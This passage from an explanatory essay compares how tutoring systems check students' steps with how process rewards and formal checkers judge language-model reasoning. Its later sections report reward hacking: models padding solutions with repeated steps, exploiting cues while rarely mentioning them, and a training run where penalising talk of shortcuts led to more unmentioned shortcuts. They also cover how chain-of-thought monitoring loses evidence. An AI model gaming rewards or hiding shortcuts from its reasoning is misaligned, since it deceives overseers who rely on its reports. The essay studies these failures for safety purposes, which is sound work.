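They then removed about a third of the faulty proofs, those with types of failure that usually came from the Lean code. Even in the two largest categories they kept, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. That count may be too high, since language models tend to accept invalid proofs. Still, a step that fails in Lean is not always wrong. The checker may have lacked a way to confirm it, like a tracer that has no rule for x − 4 = 6.

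The problem was worse in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026). When a model had to write a complete Lean proof after its prose reasoning, only 13.77% of attempts on one logic test and 4.35% on a harder one earned the reward. The proofs Lean accepted were often a single command with little relation to the prose. The model's answers and reasoning were both worse than with outcome rewards, so the paper proposes a simpler structured format for the intermediate steps.

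A checker that wrongly rejects just 2% of sound steps, independently, will reject at least one step in 64% of flawless 50-step solutions.

### Errors that disappear in translation

A translator can also hide an error from the checker by correcting it. Suppose a language model is translating the step to 3x − 4 = 18 into Lean and instead writes 3x − 12 = 18, the correct result. Lean can prove the translated claim, so the original wrong line passes.

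Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this silent correction. They took 12,784 steps from error-free solutions and had a language model alter each slightly to make it invalid. They gave both versions to eight translation systems. If a prover could prove the translation of an altered step, the translator had almost certainly lost the error.

The four translators built for this purpose often repaired wrong steps, and those that were best at translating correct steps were also the most likely to do so. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training them to produce correct Lean. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, repaired wrong steps less often.

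A mistake in translating a step into Lean can be hard to spot. In one example, a translator declared x to be a natural number instead of a real number in a step that assumed 3ˣ = 5. No natural number satisfies that equation, and a false assumption implies anything, so Lean could prove the invalid step. The same problem can occur in the algebra example. If x has to be a natural number, 3x = 22 has no solution, so Lean would accept x = 100 as the next line.

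*HERMES* (2025) translates the Lean statement back into prose and uses a language model to compare its meaning with the original. This could reveal that 3x − 4 had become 3x − 12. But the comparison relies on a language model's judgment, which formal checking was supposed to make less necessary.

Mistranslating a problem can also cause a checker to reject correct steps or accept wrong ones. In one of FoVer's published examples, Jorge is 16 in 2005 and Simon is 24 years older, so Simon should be 45 in 2010, but the generated premises make him more than 2,000 years old. Isabelle labels the steps correctly given those premises. This does little harm in FoVer, whose PRM is given the same formal problem, but a checker that relied on this translation to judge solutions to the original word problem would approve the line that leads to the impossible age.

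### Reference solutions and rubrics

SQL-Tutor compares a student's query with a stored one, and a developer can likewise compare a model's reasoning with a stored solution. If the stored solution begins 3x − 12 = 18, comparing line by line locates the error but also rejects x − 4 = 6, which is correct. The developer can instead substitute the stored answer, x = 10, into every line. This checks the constraint that the original solution must satisfy each line, and it allows any correct method.

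A language model can make a looser comparison. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge to find the first wrong step in a failed solution, given the question and the correct answer. It also describes a method that bases the reward for a failed solution on the share of steps before the first error. That share is 0.3 if the error is in the fourth of ten steps, and 0 in the algebra example. A solution with the right answer gets the full reward. This avoids penalizing a model that retracts its mistake, but it also rewards one that reaches x = 10 through two errors that cancel.

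Rubrics and checklists can also serve as rewards, including for work that has no single correct answer. A rubric lists conditions and gives each a weight. A judge, often a language model, decides which conditions the work meets, and the reward is the weighted share. This invented rubric shows how the wording matters:

| Condition | Weight | 3x − 4 = 18, never corrected | x − 4 = 6 | 3x − 4 = 18, then corrected |
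|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final answer is 10 | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The solution multiplies out the brackets to get 3x − 12 | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| The solution checks the answer in the original equation | 2 | No | No | No |
| **Reward** | | **0** | **0.5** | **0.8** |

The model that made no mistakes scores lower than the one that made a mistake and corrected it. If the second condition only required the solution to remove the brackets correctly, both would score 0.8. A condition that names an expected step has the same weakness as an incomplete tracer, while one that states a principle works more like a constraint. A rubric condition can also deduct points for a known error, such as multiplying only the first term, which makes it a kind of buggy rule.

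*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the judge with "contracts", which are automatic checks based on the types of input and output that each operation declares. They don't need labelled steps or a learned model to assess the steps. But a contract that only required each line to be an equation in x would accept 3x − 4 = 18. To reject it, someone would have to add the condition that the solution stays the same from one line to the next.

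### Subjects without agreed rules

Many subjects lack the agreed rules that algebra has. *VeriCoT* (2025) tries to extend formal checking to legal and biomedical questions. It translates each reasoning step into logic, and a language model supplies the premises from the source text or common knowledge. Steps that fail the check strongly predict wrong answers.

The logic can show only that a conclusion follows from those premises. Suppose a contract requires delivery within a reasonable time, and a model concludes that six weeks was too long. A solver can confirm the conclusion if it is given "six weeks is unreasonable" as a premise, but the parties disagree about that premise. The paper acknowledges that the premises may be unfounded, that the translation may be wrong, and that its logic can't express some statements.

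A rubric can at least require the model to discuss the nature of the goods and what the parties expected. But experts may disagree about which considerations matter, and a model can mention all of them and still reason badly. Tutoring systems have the same problem in subjects where teachers disagree about what makes an answer good.

### Whether language models remove the cost of writing rules

Older tutors took hundreds of hours of skilled work to build for each hour of instruction, and language models can now do much of that work. LeanPRM used no human labels. FoVer labels a solution with one call to a language model, while labelling a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 80 calls.

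Notes written by instructors can still improve a language model's feedback. *From Explanation to Diagnosis* (Jin, Dass and Goel, 2026) describes Ivy, a language-model coach for a university AI course. For each wrong answer to nine quiz questions, instructors wrote a record of the likely misconception behind it and suitable help. Raters scored Ivy's feedback from 0 to 2. With these records, the average score for giving students a clear next step rose from 0.47 to 1.32, and the average for addressing their particular misconception rose from 0.95 to 1.50. Accuracy did not improve significantly. Without the records, Ivy tended to explain the correct procedure again. The study was small and did not test whether students learned more, and earlier experiments suggest that re-explaining the procedure may work just as well.

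When a language model writes the rules, the main remaining work is checking them. A generated rule can be tested like software, on lines with known verdicts. For the algebra example, these should include the incorrect 3x − 4 = 18, the unexpected but correct x − 4 = 6, and an error that is later retracted. The tests need an independent source because if the same model writes the solution, the rule and the tests, and treats 3(x − 4) as equal to 3x − 4, all three may contain that error and the tests would miss it.

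Lean's fixed rules prevent that failure, provided the translation is faithful. In mathematics, people can therefore concentrate on checking translations and rejected steps, while in law or medicine they also have to check the rules. Even in mathematics, this checking can require an expert. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of LeanPRM-Bench's 200 proofs. Those proofs may be especially difficult, or some of their labels may be wrong, and someone has to read the proofs to find out.

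## What if the steps shown are not the steps that produced the answer?

Rules, constraints and proof assistants can check only what a learner writes. Researchers first noticed this problem in students, who can enter a correct step without doing the reasoning behind it. A language model can likewise write a sound derivation of an answer it reached in some other way.

### Students who game the system

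*Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* describes how the tutors from Anderson's group break each problem into steps, which makes the student's thinking visible. But some students fill in the steps without much thinking. They click through the hints until the last one gives the answer, which researchers call help abuse, or enter 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until the tutor accepts a number. Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2004) called this gaming the system in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom*. Baker's *Gaming the System* traces the first report of it to 1973, when students took computer lessons by teletype.

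To measure gaming, Baker and colleagues observed 70 students aged about 12 to 14 during a two-period lesson on scatterplots. Observers watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in a preset order, while appearing to look elsewhere. Gaming took up 3% of the students' time, and the observers saw 24% of the students do it at least once.

The true share was probably higher, because the observers watched each student only about eight times. A student who games 10% of the time has a 43% chance of not gaming during any of eight random observations. *Why students engage in gaming the system behavior in interactive learning environments* reports that 10% to 40% of students game the system, a range that covers several tutoring systems.

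Students who gamed more scored lower on a test after the lesson (correlation −0.38). Scores on that test correlated about as strongly with scores before the lesson (0.32) and with general academic achievement (0.36). Students spent much more time chatting about other things (11%) than gaming, but chatting had a weaker correlation with their test scores (−0.19), which was not statistically significant. Lost time is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation for the lower scores.

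The eight students who gamed most had also known very little beforehand, so Baker and colleagues compared them with others who started equally low:

| Group | Students | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed most | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never seen gaming, and scored 17% or less beforehand | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| All students never seen gaming | 53 | 49% | 78% |

The first two groups began level and finished 24 points apart. One of them had only eight students, so the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). It also doesn't prove that gaming caused the lower scores. Students may game on the steps they find hardest, or they may care more about finishing than about learning. Boredom is a less likely reason, because the students who gamed most were off task in other ways about as often as those who never gamed. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* links gaming to frustration and reports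 that gaming predicts lower state test scores and lower college enrolment.

Designers have tried to make gaming harder. They introduced several levels of hints partly because students had overused a feature that gave the answer on demand, but students could still click through the levels. Baker and colleagues warned of an arms race in which students get around each redesign and the changes hamper everyone else. They also suggested an "effort meter" that teachers could use in grading, but acknowledged that students might then just try to appear to be making an effort.

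Another approach is to detect gaming and respond only to the students who do it. Baker, Corbett and colleagues trained a program to recognise gaming from the tutor's logs (*Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*). Detection is difficult because each class may invent its own strategies, and the same behaviour can look quite different in the logs of another lesson. The Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System* reports that one response that dealt with the material a student had gamed through halved the frequency of gaming.

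A laboratory test can miss the problem. One of Baker's colleagues found that students in the laboratory stopped gaming when asked. In classrooms, students usually started again as soon as the teacher walked away.

### Steps that experts leave out

Missing steps can also be a sign of skill. Koedinger and Anderson reported in 1990 that experts planning a geometry proof concentrated on the key steps and skipped the less important ones. A student who goes straight from 3(x − 4) = 18 to x = 10 may have worked out x − 4 = 6 mentally, or may have practised enough to solve the equation in a single step. A tutor receives the same line in either case, or if the student copied the answer.

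Making experts write every step doesn't solve this, because they would reconstruct steps they hadn't used. The proof would be correct but would misrepresent how they found it.

### Testing whether a model's reasoning is faithful

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may settle on an answer before writing a justification for it. It may need to write text to carry out a computation that the words don't describe. Or it may conceal some of its reasoning from readers.

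Cue-based tests look for the first kind. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a cue such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the cue. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

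Both models are now old, and newer ones don't all show the same trend. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra was less faithful than an earlier model in some scenarios.

A cue test can reveal an omission but can't show that the rest of the reasoning is faithful. Perturbation tests check whether the model uses what it has written. Suppose a researcher changes the line 3x = 30 to 3x = 33 and lets the model continue. If it answers 11, it used the altered line. If it still answers 10, it may already have had the answer, or it may have corrected the altered line. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, regardless of further training.

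No single test detects every kind of unfaithfulness, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from a set of tests. No leading developer does this. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures two simpler properties: whether a person can follow the reasoning, and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. The expert's reconstructed proof would do well on both even though it isn't faithful.

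### Reasoning without writing it down

Models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, links this ability to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a model that predicted text better would have a lower perplexity.

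Wang and colleagues found that models built on base models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) draws the same conclusion from a wider collection of evidence.

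This resembles how human experts write down less of their work as they do more of it in their heads. It is consistent with the finding that larger models follow their written steps more, because a model may depend on its steps for problems that are hard for it and need none for problems that were hard for earlier models. A network can still do only a limited amount of computation before writing each token, so very long calculations should continue to leave some trace in the text.

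### How training exploits a reward

Reinforcement learning can produce the right behaviour for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the program learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

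Step rewards can fail in a similar way. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Gao and colleagues found that models could earn high rewards from some PRMs by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, such as writing 3x = 30 ten times. Each repetition is true and follows from the line before, so a constraint on the algebra wouldn't reject it. Some models trained with these PRMs did worse than models rewarded only for correct answers. The researchers addressed this by limiting the total reward a solution could accumulate. DeepSeek expected its models to exploit PRMs too, which was one reason it didn't use them to train R1.

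A model can also exploit a reward without mentioning it, even when the reward doesn't depend on its reasoning. The Anthropic researchers trained models on questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the models for giving those answers. The models learned to exploit the cues on more than 99% of questions, but in most of the experiments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

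### Google's accidental penalty

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

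| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions that go with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Frequency of words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who looked only at the second row might wrongly conclude that the penalty had worked. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, in line with the first row, from 1,000 to 1,260, the unmentioned ones would have risen from 112 to about 459. The mentioned ones would have fallen by only 10%, from 888 to about 801, so the model was probably also using fewer such words when it did mention a shortcut.

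In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although the evidence comes from one small run and one comparison.

Similar accidents at other companies did less obvious damage. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) reports that graders had access to the written reasoning while OpenAI was training several models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but still aims to avoid such grading. According to Redwood Research's review of that post, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, a similar error affected 8% of the training episodes for three models.

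The amount and kind of pressure may explain the difference. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, so a model could avoid it by not discussing them. OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning, but this had no easily measured effect on their scores.

Redwood Research considers OpenAI's evidence moderately strong but says it could miss a narrow effect. If a model mentioned harmful goals in one attempt in a thousand, and the grader marked down only those attempts, training could remove the mentions without changing OpenAI's overall monitorability score.

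### A tutor's verdict and a reward

The Google result shows where the comparison between tutoring and training is weakest. Baker, Roll and colleagues note in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* that students approach a tutor with different goals and attitudes. A student might want to understand the subject, pass an exam or get home early. When the tutor marks a line as wrong, the student can rework it, ask for help or start guessing. The mark changes what the student knows only if the student acts on it.

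A training algorithm changes the weights directly, without waiting for the model to decide what to do with a reward. Suppose that passing a check earns 1 point and mentioning a shortcut costs half a point. If a shortcut always passes the check and honest work passes it 60% of the time, the average rewards are:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 0.5 |
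| Does the work honestly | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

The penalty partly works, because honest work now receives more reward than a shortcut shown in the steps. But a shortcut left out of the steps receives the most reward, so training favours it. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

Training can also make a rare behaviour common. If the unmentioned shortcut starts in 1% of attempts and each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5, it will occur in more than half of attempts after 12 rounds. In the classrooms that Baker and colleagues observed, every student could use the same loopholes, but the researchers saw only a quarter of the students do so.

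A student who games a tutor tends to learn less mathematics, which a separate test can reveal. But a model that games its reward learns to do so more often, and will keep doing it in any test with the same loophole.

The contrast between students and models isn't absolute. Students also respond to incentives, and models begin reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training that a reward may not remove. Some models also reason about how someone will evaluate them, much as a student might think about how to get past a tutor. OpenAI calls this metagaming and reports that it has increased across several kinds of test. A model would need it to get around safeguards, though it isn't harmful in itself.

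### Whether sound steps are worth rewarding

Step rewards can still improve reasoning. They raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on mathematics problems, and in one experiment on logic tasks, rewarding the reasoning with a modest weight prevented a decline that outcome rewards had caused. Korbak and colleagues accept that process supervision may make reasoning less faithful, but say it could also lead models to reason in safer ways and help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to check.

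Whether a step is valid doesn't depend on how the model found it. The line x − 4 = 6 follows from 3(x − 4) = 18 even if the model guessed that x was 10 and wrote the algebra afterwards. When someone wants a proof, they want the written argument itself, and a reward for valid steps can improve that argument whether or not it shows how the model reached its answer.

Diagnosis depends more on faithfulness. A developer who read the algebra would conclude that the model can divide both sides by 3. If the model had instead guessed the answer, it might fail on 3(x − 4) = 10, whose solution, 22/3, is much harder to guess. A PRM that gave guesses lower scores would make the developer's mistake more likely, because a model that guessed would score higher by presenting its answer as the result of algebra.

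What the reward penalises therefore matters. Penalising a false line encourages the model to write a true one. But Google's penalty could fall on a true statement that the model was taking a shortcut, and the model could avoid the penalty by leaving that statement out.

Some rewards may make reasoning more useful to a reader. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the model's output. If a reader would give the model's answer a 25% chance before reading the reasoning and a 90% chance afterwards, the reasoning was informative. The method needs neither step labels nor a monitor to train against. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative because of earlier training, and in models without this problem.

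However, informative reasoning isn't necessarily faithful. A reader can predict an answer perfectly from a justification the model wrote after choosing it. The method makes a model's reasoning agree better with its output, so it is more useful for predicting what the model will do than for finding out why.

### Reading the reasoning without grading it

A developer can also read a model's reasoning to diagnose problems without using it in the reward. Reasoning that is not fully faithful is still useful for this. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was much better at detecting a more capable model's shortcuts in coding tasks when it could read that model's reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs.

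If a model mentions a shortcut in its reasoning, that is good evidence that it considered one. But a model can also take a shortcut without mentioning it, so the lack of a mention is weaker evidence that it took none. In Google's run, a perfect reader of the reasoning would have found 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training and 64% at the end. The penalty had weakened the evidence that the developers would need to tell whether it was working.

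Training can affect a model's written reasoning even when the reward doesn't score it. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model often uses some of the same weights to write its reasoning and its final output, so training the output to look good can change the reasoning too. Using diagnoses to guide training can have a similar effect. If developers read the reasoning to find loopholes, fix every one they find, and train again, the loopholes that remain will tend to be the ones that models don't mention.

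The same problem affects a compromise in which developers reward the steps of the final solution and read the reasoning before it without rewarding it. Redwood Research thinks that the effects on reasoning of training the output, and of training on text written by earlier models, could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.
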